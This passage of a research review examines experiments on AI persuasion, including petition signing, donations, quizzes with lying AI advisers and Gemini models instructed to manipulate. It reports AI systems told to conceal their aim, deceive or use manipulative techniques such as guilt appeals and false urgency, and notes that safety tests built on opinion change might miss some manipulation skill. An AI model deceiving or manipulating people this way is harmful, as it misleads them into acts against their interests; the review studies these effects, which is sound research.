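In September 2026, the researchers asked everyone to take part again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments did, a median of ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

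*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* treats the lasting effect on opinion as evidence against demand effects, because people are unlikely to spend months telling researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. This is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that wore off or answers given to please the researchers, and the follow-up can't distinguish between the two.

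Participants' desire to please the researchers is less likely to explain the AI's lead over human persuaders than its effect compared with the control group. The AI and the human debaters argued for the same side, so participants could give the answer they thought the researchers wanted just as easily after talking to either. Wanting to please the researchers would inflate the AI's lead only if its long messages made the preferred answer more obvious.

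### Paying people to be right

Another way to discourage obliging answers is to pay participants for correct ones. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, in which a persuader tried to influence people taking a quiz. (Other researchers cite the paper under Philipp Schoenegger, another lead author.) Suppose a right answer earns 50p, and a participant thinks the persuader's answer has a 30% chance of being right and the alternative 70%. Choosing the persuader's answer out of politeness would cost the participant 20p on average, but nothing if correct answers were unpaid.

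The payment gives participants a reason to choose the answer they believe is correct, but only where the answer can be checked. Nobody can mark an opinion on immigration right or wrong, so the political experiments have no equivalent payment.

In the first study, 888 people each answered ten two-option questions on trivia, common misconceptions and future events. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input might not be helpful.

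| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed persuader, right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed persuader, wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Correct when persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct when persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

The rates of following overstate Claude's influence. People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so many of those who "followed" Claude to a wrong answer would have chosen it anyway. Claude's actual effect was to lower accuracy from 70% to 55%. That drop is still about twice the one the human persuaders caused, and it reduced the quiz takers' earnings.

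In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first study. The model was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the first study's because the two groups of participants took part at different times and weren't randomly assigned.

The two comparisons with human persuaders differ on whether words of certainty help explain AI's advantage. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", than humans did. These words were associated with more compliance and explained a small part of Claude's advantage. In the experiments with debaters, the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and was still more persuasive. The tasks may explain the difference, since sounding certain could be a useful hint in a quiz with two possible answers, but people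 may want reasons when judging a policy.

### Learning to distrust the persuader

The quiz also suggests how people respond once they have reason to doubt the source. Claude's influence fell by about one percentage point with each question, while the human persuaders' influence held steady. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues then looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. These people had good reason to think their partner ignorant or dishonest. Quiz takers followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% of the time afterwards. The rate barely changed with human persuaders.

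People who had caught Claude out still followed it 60.5% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than if they had ignored it. Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, so someone who ignored it would agree with it on about half the questions, however much they knew. They would agree when both were right and when both were wrong, and with an even split these cases always add up to 50%.

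The quiz takers may have accepted advice from a source they doubted, but this isn't good evidence that they accepted claims they doubted. Someone can think an adviser is unreliable and still find its next argument convincing, as the students in the earlier quiz with a bad adviser seem to have done. The analysis is also exploratory, and it infers people's distrust from their confidence in an answer instead of asking them about it.

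Paying for correct answers makes it harder to study whether people follow suggestions they doubt. In a quiz with two options and the same reward for getting either one right, the break-even probability is 50%, so anyone who picks an answer he thinks is probably wrong can expect to earn less than if he had picked the other. The payment therefore discourages people from following suggestions they disbelieve, as well as from humouring the researchers. Unlike the buyer of the cheap supplement, a quiz taker has no sensible reason to act on a claim he thinks is probably false.

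### Averaging opinions and actions together

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates. Overall, the difference in persuasiveness was almost exactly zero.

Results from a 100-point scale, a five-point scale and a quiz had to be converted to a common unit, Hedges' g, before they could be combined. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a slight correction for small samples. In the paid quiz, for example, people followed Claude 7.6 percentage points more often than they followed humans, and the standard deviation was about 20 points, which gives a g of about 0.38. The g would also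 be 0.38 if an AI moved agreement with a policy by 8 points more than a human writer did and the ratings had a standard deviation of 21.

The pooled figure was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. Every study compared AI with humans, so this means the two did about equally well on average, not that AI failed to persuade anyone. The search ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages, most of them by models as old as GPT-3. The result doesn't contradict the later victories over debaters, in which newer models held fast conversations full of facts.

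The individual results varied a good deal, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Together, the model, the subject and the format (conversation or single message) seemed to explain most of these differences. But the researchers warn that a formula with five adjustable terms will fit 12 numbers fairly well even if the terms have little to do with the cause.

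Using a common unit also hides differences in what the estimates measure. Of the 12 estimates, ten are labelled "attitude", one "intention" and one "behaviour". Two of the ten attitude estimates are ratings of how effective a message seemed, not changes in anyone's opinion. The intention estimate records what people said they would do. The behaviour estimate is the rate at which people followed the persuader in the paid quiz, where picking an answer is close to stating a belief. None of the 12 comes from a situation where people could easily disbelieve a claim and act on it anyway.

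Even with better measures of action, averaging could hide a difference between AI's effects on opinion and on action. Suppose AI beat human persuaders by 0.3 on opinion and lost to them by 0.3 on action. An equal number of estimates of each would average zero, and AI and humans would look equally persuasive. With ten opinion estimates for every action estimate, the average would be about 0.25, and AI would look more persuasive overall. Hölbling and colleagues also took only one outcome from each experiment, choosing the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. This keeps the estimates independent, but it discards any difference between what the same people said and what they did, which was the most informative result in the petition experiments described earlier.

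### The people who stayed opposed

Because the opinion experiments used random assignment, they are strong evidence that the conversations changed people's stated opinions of a policy. A little of the change from conversations with AI remained months later.

In the comparison with debaters, 52% of the people who had opposed a policy still rated it below the middle of the scale after talking to the AI. Some of them might have signed a petition for the policy anyway if the AI had asked, because they had enjoyed talking to it, or because signing would take ten seconds and the policy had some chance of doing good. The researchers gave them nothing to sign, so the results include only their ratings.

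The charity experiment measured donations, which are actions, but it can't fill this gap. The donors had talked about a different subject, and the researchers didn't compare their donations with what they believed about the AI's claims. Two opponents could have given the same ratings as each other, both before and after the conversation, even if only one of them would have signed.

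## Experiments that record both opinions and actions

Researchers can identify people who act on a suggestion they doubt only if they record an opinion and an action from the same person and leave that person free to act against the opinion. Four teams recorded both in studies published in 2026, using petitions, bonus money, a lottery prize and an imaginary donation. The teams differed in how much freedom they gave participants and in whether they reported individuals' actions or only group averages.

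### Signing a real petition

The two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight petitions from real organisations, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the suffering of mother pigs. Participants got one petition at random and rated their support for it and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales.

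About four in five participants then talked to the persuading AI, which had instructions not to reveal its aim. The others had the neutral conversation, about a subject such as recycling. Everyone rated the petition and the organisation again before getting the chance to sign it.

Participants who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished as having signed.

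The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, they also affected what people did with money. Participants had a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give away any part of it. Those who had talked to the persuading AI gave the organisation 8p more on average. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the organisation keep the money they had raised for it instead of switching it to another charity. Participants could raise this money by clicking up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked to the persuading AI made 2.3 more clicks on average, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

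The control group had not discussed the petition before being invited to sign it, so some of the extra signatures may have come from people who only needed to hear about the cause. The researchers would have needed another group, whose AI described the petition without arguing for it, to separate the effect of hearing about the cause from the effect of being urged to sign.

### What changed opinions and what got signatures

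The first study compared 15 versions of the conversation, made by combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction. The AI had to give facts about the petition's subject, give facts about the organisation, or follow an instruction drawn at random from a pool of 200. Facts about the subject raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random instructions. But facts about the subject raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions.

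The second study compared eight strategies taken from research on persuasion. Giving facts about the subject changed opinions most, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. Describing all the techniques to the model and letting it choose among them raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

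Likewise, in the first study, the versions of the conversation that participants said taught them more also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87) but didn't get more signatures (−0.15). The correlations were nearly identical in the second study.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives changes of opinion but not of behaviour, and that rankings based on opinion may mislead anyone who cares about behaviour. Conversations full of facts did still change behaviour, raising signing by 16.2 points, but they worked no better than other kinds of persuasion, and slightly worse in the second study.

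The low correlations mentioned earlier between effects on opinion and effects on signing (0.05 and 0.18) are also very uncertain. The margin of error runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study, which compared 15 versions, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, which compared eight, so a strong link in the second study is possible. Signing also hardly varied between versions in the first study. Only about 430 people talked to each version, so chance alone would typically shift each version's signing rate by about two percentage points. If the real differences were smaller than that, no measure of opinion could have predicted them.

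The second study's finding that facts performed poorly is better evidence, because the researchers planned that comparison in advance and the strategies differed by more than chance would explain. It supports the narrower conclusion that the instructions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures.

### Comparing conversations and comparing people

Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero between minds changed and signatures wouldn't show that people sign petitions they oppose. Suppose a researcher tries two prompts, each on 100 people who oppose a petition. The first changes 40 minds and the second changes 10, but each gets 10 signatures. Changing more minds brought no extra signatures, yet everyone who signed could be someone whose mind had changed.

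The researcher can't tell from these totals why people signed. Perhaps all 20 signers had changed their minds, and nobody acted against their own opinion. Or perhaps all 20 still opposed the petition and signed to end the conversation.

Evidence of this kind is condition-level, meaning that it compares the averages of groups that got different treatments. To find people who act on suggestions they doubt, researchers need individual-level evidence, which links each person's opinion to that same person's action. Even if average opinions and actions were highly correlated across conditions, some people could still be acting despite their doubts. For example, a friendlier chatbot might change more minds and also leave more of the unconvinced too embarrassed to refuse, so persuasion and reluctant compliance would rise together.

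Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to analysing individuals by grouping participants according to their views before the conversation. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions moved mostly among people who didn't. The researchers compare this to the difference in politics between winning people over and getting supporters to turn out.

The split between supporters and non-supporters is too coarse to show much about doubters. In the first study, supporters were people who had rated the petition above 5 out of 7, so those who were mildly in favour and gave it a 5 counted as non-supporters. A signature from a non-supporter therefore wouldn't show that the signer had opposed the petition.

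### Opinions and bonus money in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with one-sided arguments. After marking their position again, they got two offers. One was to do something that cost no money, such as signing a petition or talking to a professional adviser. The other would cost them some or all of a bonus.

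The researchers scored opinion changes according to where a person began. People who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards counted as "flipped" if they crossed the middle of the scale. People who started on the same side, or exactly in the middle, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end. Someone who began at 60 had to reach 80, while someone who began at 90 had to reach only 95.

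The table shows the published counts as percentages, combining all three countries. The version of the AI without manipulative instructions still had a side to promote, but its instructions prohibited deception.

| | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
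| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

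Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 327 people flipped after talking to the manipulative AI and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, although the share of people who flipped less than doubled, from 35% to 65%.

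In every subject, the AI had a smaller effect on spending than on flipping opinions. In finance, the manipulative AI raised the rate of opinion flips by 30 percentage points and the rate of staking money by 10. In policy, it raised flips by 18 points and donations by under 3, though the increase in donations could have been due to chance. In health, it raised flips by 9 points and made no detectable difference to either action.

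Requesting a consultation with an adviser is an odd measure of commitment, because both keen and worried people may do it. The study treats a request as a sign that someone wants to act on the investment strategy or take the supplement, but a person who suspects that the AI has talked him into a bad investment also has a good reason to ask for a professional opinion. This may be why the measure barely changed.

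In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their views less often than British and American participants but accepted both kinds of offer more often. Ranking the countries by opinion would again give a different order from ranking them by action. However, the researchers combined the AI and card groups for these tests, so the differences reflect responses to the whole experiment rather than the AI's effect in each country. The bonuses were also worth different amounts (in the policy experiments, £3 in the UK and 180 rupees in India).

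### Offers that matched the participant's opinion

The policy experiments had the same limitation as the supplement experiment described earlier. The petition and the charity always matched the participant's own final position. Suppose a woman opposes ending a tax break for private schools and remains just as opposed after talking to an AI that wants to end it. She might have signed the AI's petition anyway, to be agreeable, but the website offers her only the petition to keep the tax break. If she signs that one, she is acting on her own opinion. In finance, too, participants could stake money only on the strategy they had just chosen.

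Nobody in these experiments could act against a stated position, so the design guaranteed that the earlier table's cell for people who act while doubting would be empty. The researchers could observe only the opposite case, in which people came to accept a view but then wouldn't spend money on it. To record both cases, an experiment would have to offer everyone the action that the AI had recommended. A later section discusses this design.

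The matching also made the two kinds of score depend on each other. Akbulut and colleagues define the petition score as signatures on the AI's side, and only people who ended up on that side saw its petition. Each person who switched to the AI's side therefore became able to sign. If everyone who began undecided or on the AI's side finished on its side, about 77% of the people who talked to the manipulative AI could have signed its petition, compared with 69% of those who read the cards. On that assumption, 52% and 49% of those who could sign did so. By this rough estimate, more than half of the gap in signatures came from the AI winning over more people, and the rest from a higher signing rate among those who could sign.

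Google DeepMind describes these experiments as the foundation for how it tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, along with cyberattacks, AI research and weapons such as biological ones. A model could be very good at getting people to act without changing their opinions, but this skill would not raise its score on tests built this way.

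### When individual conversations mislead

In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to search the transcripts for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. The model detected at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the other version. Yet similar shares of people switched sides on the policy after talking to each version. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, this is fairly good evidence that using more of these techniques did not make the AI much more persuasive.

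The researchers also compared individual conversations. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The researchers did not randomly assign these techniques, so the techniques may not have caused the differences. For example, the AI may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

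Linking each person's opinions to their actions has the same problem. If people who distrust a chatbot buy less, the distrust may have stopped them, or being short of money may have caused both the distrust and the lower spending. An experiment avoids this problem if it randomly assigns something that causes doubt and then records each person's opinion and action.

### A trusted adviser and an unchanged donation

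*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that only had to give advice, whereas the previous two studies gave the AI a side to argue. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide before the draw how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The analysis covers 572 people, including the human advisers.

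Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the human advisers, and found its advice more convincing by 0.91 standard deviations. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons more often. Yet people who had talked to it planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those with a human adviser and £30.40 for those who had decided alone, though none of these differences in planned giving was statistically significant.

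With only the ratings, a researcher would probably have expected the AI to have more influence on the donations. But the paper's full title ends by saying that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The AI group gave £4.60 less than the people who decided alone, with a margin of error from about £10 less to £1 more. An experiment this size can't rule out that talking to the AI made people give noticeably less.

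The advice would also have had little effect on average giving even if everyone had followed it. Human advisers named an amount in a third of conversations, and the AI did so in just under two-thirds. When they named one, the humans suggested £35.90 on average and the AI £36.70, not far above what people gave without advice. If everyone had planned to give £30, and everyone who heard an amount had adopted it in full, average giving would have risen by about £2 with a human adviser and £4 with the AI. The experiment would usually have missed effects of that size.

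When the researchers asked the AI directly to make the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it was more moderate and adapted to the person it was advising. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and never openly challenged a plan. This may explain why the result differs from that of the charity experiment described earlier, where an AI instructed to persuade raised giving by 21p in the pound.

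Agreement doesn't seem to explain why people trusted the AI, though. Among those who talked to it, people who felt it agreed with them trusted it only slightly more (a correlation of 0.22). Feeling that it agreed with them was even more weakly linked to finding its advice convincing.

Two features of the design may have made the donations harder to influence. First, people with an adviser had to state a provisional amount before the conversation and may have felt bound by it, while people who decided alone stated no such amount. Second, the stakes were smaller than £97 suggests. If one winner came from the roughly 420 people who made a decision, promising £10 more cost each of them about 2p on average. With so little at stake, people may mostly have expressed what sort of person they wanted to be, and a short chat is unlikely to change that.

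This experiment concerns doubt about the source, not about a claim. Someone can believe that mosquito nets save lives and still prefer to keep the money, so the size of a donation doesn't show whether the donor believed the adviser's facts. At the group level, a large difference in trust came with no clear difference in what people did. Acceptance also varied without a matching change in trust in the lottery experiments by Sah and colleagues, but there the advisers were recommending something that people would otherwise have avoided. This contrast matters because distrust can't stop people from following advice that asks for almost nothing new.

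### The same people over four weeks

Carrillo and colleagues collected the most detailed records of individuals. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had four conversations, a week apart, with the same AI model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each one, they rated how convinced they still were by their original arguments and how far the conversation had changed their opinion. They also decided how to split a hypothetical €100 with a charity.

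Most people who began strongly convinced stayed that way through all four weeks, although many also reported that the conversations had changed their opinion a fair amount. Carrillo and colleagues suggest reading these reports of change as a feeling of having been influenced, not as a measure of changed belief. The same caution applies to studies of doubt. A person who tells a researcher "it didn't really convince me" is also reporting a feeling, and may have been persuaded more or less than they think.

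Trust in AI was the best predictor of feeling influenced. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that AI can persuade only psychologically susceptible people. But every participant talked to an AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers would have changed over the four weeks without it. People who trust AI may also be more willing to credit it with influencing them.

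The measured characteristics of the person and the conversation explained 5.5% of the variation in how people split the €100, compared with 17.4% of the variation in how influenced they felt. Accounting for stable differences between people raised the first figure to 43%, so how much someone kept depended far more on who they were than on that week's conversation.

These records do concern individuals, but they don't show which people accepted a suggestion they doubted, because how to split the money was a separate question from the one people had discussed. A participant who doubted everything the AI told him about climate change could still give €50 to a climate charity because he had always cared about the subject. In the first three exchanges, the website also encouraged doubt by offering ready-made replies that asked for more detail, told the AI it was wrong or asked whether it was sure.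 Some of the scepticism in the transcripts may come from participants who clicked whichever reply was most convenient.

### Looking for doubters in the data

The four sets of experiments leave different gaps.

| | Opinion recorded | Action recorded | Could people act against their opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Support for a petition | Signing it, giving money | Yes, but the published results don't count those who did |
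| Akbulut and colleagues | Position on a policy, investment or product | Signing, donating, staking, buying | No, because offers matched the final position |
| Maier and colleagues | Trust in the adviser | Promised share of a prize | They could follow an adviser they distrusted, but the advice asked for little |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Conviction and felt influence | Imaginary donation | Yes, but nobody had recommended the donation |

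Maier and colleagues' data could in principle show whether people followed an adviser they distrusted. A clear case would be a participant who planned to give £20, heard a suggestion of £50 from an adviser he thought incompetent, and settled on £45. However, most of the distrusted advisers were human, and only about 50 people heard an amount from a human adviser. Few of those amounts can have been far from what the person already had in mind.

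The petition experiments offer the best chance of finding people who acted against their opinion, because the researchers have published the data and everyone was free to sign, whatever their opinion of the petition. Asking for ratings just before offering the petition may have discouraged some of these people from signing, since someone who has just rated a petition 2 out of 7 may feel foolish signing it. Anyone who signed despite a low rating should still appear in the data.

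It is fairer to count these people as a share of everyone who opposed the petition at the start than as a share of those who still opposed it after the chat. Suppose 100 opponents talk to the persuading AI and another 100, the control group, have the neutral chat. If the persuading AI wins over the 40 who were least firm, the remaining 60 are more stubborn than the control group, so they may sign less often even if the AI pressured some of them into signing. If six of the original 100 in the persuading AI's group and one of the 100 in the control group stayed opposed but signed, the AI would seem to have obtained about five signatures from people it had not convinced.

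Those five people might still believe everything the AI told them. A man could accept its figures on child poverty but oppose the petition because he thinks the country can't afford the benefits it asks for. A rating of support for the petition can't show whether he doubts the AI's claims or only its recommendation.

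## Experiments on taking advice from an unreliable AI

A quiz avoids part of this problem, because an adviser who says the answer is B is also recommending B. Researchers can also create doubt about the adviser, instead of waiting for it to arise, by randomly giving some people an adviser with a bad record and letting them discover how bad it is. They can then see whether those people still follow its advice.

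### First answer, advice, final answer

Most of these experiments use what psychologists call the judge-adviser design. A participant (the judge) answers a question alone, hears the adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. Researchers first used the design with human advisers. Of the 22 studies of AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide both before and after the advice. A few showed the advice together with the question. In that case, researchers cannot tell whether a person who gives the AI's answer took it from the AI or would have given it anyway.

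When people choose between options, researchers often report a switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the adviser's answer. Suppose a woman answers 20 questions and a chatbot disagrees with her on eight of them. If she changes to its answer on six of the eight, her switch rate is 75%. Her agreement rate, the share of all 20 final answers that match the chatbot's, would be 90%, but she had chosen 12 of those 18 matching answers before she saw its advice. Some researchers instead divide switches by all decisions, which would give her a switch rate of 30%.

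When the answer is a number, they can use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the adviser's that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a café owner thinks she needs 40 sandwiches for tomorrow, a chatbot advises 80, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 sandwiches across a gap of 40, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she ignored the chatbot and 1 if she adopted its number. If the chatbot had also said 40, the formula would divide by zero, so the measure can't be used for people who already agree with their adviser. An average of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way, or that one person in four adopted the advice in full while the rest ignored it.

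A researcher studying doubt needs to know whether the 50 is the café owner's new sales forecast or the number of sandwiches she makes. If it is her forecast, the weight of advice measures a change in belief. If it is the number she makes, she may still expect to sell 40 but make ten extra in case the chatbot is right, because a leftover sandwich costs her less than a lost customer. The weight of advice would then be 0.25 for the number she makes and 0 for her forecast, and a researcher who recorded only the first would wrongly conclude that her forecast had changed.

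### Wrong four times in a row

The first of four experiments by Jones and colleagues was the quiz in which students followed an adviser they rated poorly. Before the five conversations, each student answered 30 questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers told the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

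The first four conversations were about questions the student had felt most confident about, two of which the student had answered correctly and two incorrectly. The adviser was right in all four, two or none of these conversations, depending on the student's group. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had felt least confident about. In that conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student's first answer and was right about half the time, regardless of its earlier record.

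| | Adviser right every time | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who chose its answer on the fifth question | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Average shift in confidence towards its answer (points) | 48 | 30 | 19 |
| Would follow its advice in a real situation (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| How often it said wrong things (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Some students would have changed their answer to the fifth question without any advice, since they were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of such a change as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance falls from 50% for a student who has no idea to zero for one who is certain. Students' average confidence on this question was about 0.2, which gives a baseline of 40%.

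This baseline is an assumption, because no group answered the questions a second time without advice. People who are unsure may repeat their first answer, in which case fewer than 40% would have switched without advice and the comparison understates the adviser's influence. The 61% is also rough because it comes from about 36 students. The true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from 40%.

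The badly advised students had good reason to resist. Their adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so it disagreed with them only when they were right, and the feedback had shown that the student was right in both earlier disagreements. In a two-option quiz, an adviser that is always wrong is also as useful as one that is always right, if students do the opposite of what it says.

Students became warier for a while. When the adviser disagreed with them, 56% of this group gave in on the first question and only 35% on the fourth. The rate rose to 61% on the fifth, probably because students were less sure of their own answers. They had been about 91% confident in their answers to the first four questions and 21% confident in this one. Their opinion of the adviser had presumably not improved.

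### Did they believe the answer?

The confidence ratings can show roughly whether the students who followed the bad adviser believed its answer. A confidence of 0 means the two answers seem equally likely, so a student who is 20% confident in A gives it a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. On this reading, the 19-point shift in the table means the average student went from giving the adviser's answer a 40% chance to giving it about 59%.

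Most of those who followed the adviser seem to have come to think it was right on this question. This inference assumes that the 39% who resisted were 76% confident in their own answer, the average across all groups after the conversation. If the followers had privately doubted the answer they picked and put the slider at 0, the adviser's answer would have ended with an average chance of about 35%, lower than where it began. If the followers were also 76% confident, the average would be 58%, almost exactly what Jones and colleagues found. A few may still have followed the adviser while thinking it probably wrong, but the slider could not record that.

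The lottery choosers in Pittsburgh could see every prize, whereas the students didn't know the right answer and had an adviser arguing for a particular answer. The quiz is good evidence that people accept suggestions from a source they doubt, but weak evidence that they accept claims they doubt.

Judging by the adviser's record alone, students should have rejected its advice. Suppose a student gives his own answer a 60% chance of being right and thinks the adviser is right with probability a. When they disagree, the odds that the adviser is right are 0.4a to 0.6(1 − a), which favour the adviser only if a is above 60%. It is hard to see how a student could believe that of an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four. Either the adviser's arguments must have persuaded many students on their own merits, or students didn't think the decision worth this much care. They were taking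 part for course credit and earned nothing extra for right answers.

Students rated the adviser after learning the answer to the fifth question, so that round also affected the ratings. Roughly half of the badly advised group saw the adviser get this question right after its earlier bad advice, which should have raised their opinion of it. In the well-advised group, about half saw it make its first mistake just before they rated it, which may be why it scored only 4.1 even though 95% of students followed its advice.

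### When nobody marks the answers

People who ask a chatbot for advice are rarely told afterwards whether it was right. In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues repeated the procedure with 128 students, but without feedback. On the fifth question, 90% followed the adviser that had been right every time, and 89% followed the one that had been wrong every time. Confidence moved by 46 and 45 points, respectively.

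These students doubted some of the false answers. In the first four rounds, when the adviser disagreed with them, they gave in 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also rated the bad adviser as wrong somewhat more often (4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0). But doubting individual claims did not make them warier of the adviser when they reached a question they knew little about. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

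The two experiments took place at different times, with different students, so something other than feedback could have caused the difference. To address this, the researchers randomly chose which of the 420 students in the third experiment got feedback. They also made it much harder for the adviser to change students' answers on the last question. For each student, they used the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. By the same formula, fewer than 3% of students should have switched by chance.

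Half of the students saw only a single line saying that one of the answers was correct, with no conversation. Jones and colleagues call this line a static hint. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| | Conversation | One-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, adviser always right before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, adviser always wrong before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, adviser always right before | 38% | 19% |
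| No feedback, adviser always wrong before | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of students and the consistently right one persuaded 38%. Each group had only about 50 students, so the gap could be due to chance and doesn't show that people prefer bad advice. The 48% also doesn't show that students follow an adviser they have learned to distrust, because nobody had told them it was wrong. They rated it as less persuasive and more deceptive than the other group rated the good adviser, but they didn't switch less often.

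Of the students given feedback, 21% gave up an answer they had been almost sure of to follow an adviser they had seen fail four times. Statistically, this was not clearly above the 3% baseline. The strong result in the first experiment therefore depends on students not knowing much about the question.

Comparing hints with conversations helps to separate the effect of an adviser's arguments from the effect of its merely giving an answer. After four wrong hints, 6% of people followed a fifth, compared with 21% of those who talked to a discredited adviser. Across all conditions, 42% followed the advice given in a conversation and 17% followed a hint. But a good record raised acceptance of both hints and conversational advice, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two increases. People may have learned only how often the adviser was right, as they would with a weather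 forecast, without coming to trust it in any richer sense.

Jones and colleagues conclude from these results and those of the fourth experiment that trust in AI advisers starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. One comparison in the table fits this conclusion poorly. An adviser that had always been right persuaded 38% of students who got no feedback and 67% of those who did, so feedback confirming that it had been right seems to have made it considerably more persuasive.

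True answers were more persuasive than false ones only when the listener had some knowledge of the question. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser was about equally persuasive for true and false answers when people were 50% confident in their own answer. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But people's confidence was a poor guide to their knowledge. They were wrong on 45% of the questions they had answered with at least 90% confidence, so yielding to the adviser was often more reasonable than their confidence ratings suggested.

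Students may also have accepted some of the advice to save effort. In the first three experiments, those who said they preferred tasks requiring little thought gave in more often. A typical difference between students in this preference corresponded to a difference of about four percentage points in how often they gave in. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no more resistant than the others.

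### The same advice from a person

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Everyone got feedback. On the final question, the adviser again disagreed, this time with an answer the person had already given with high confidence, whether it was right or wrong.

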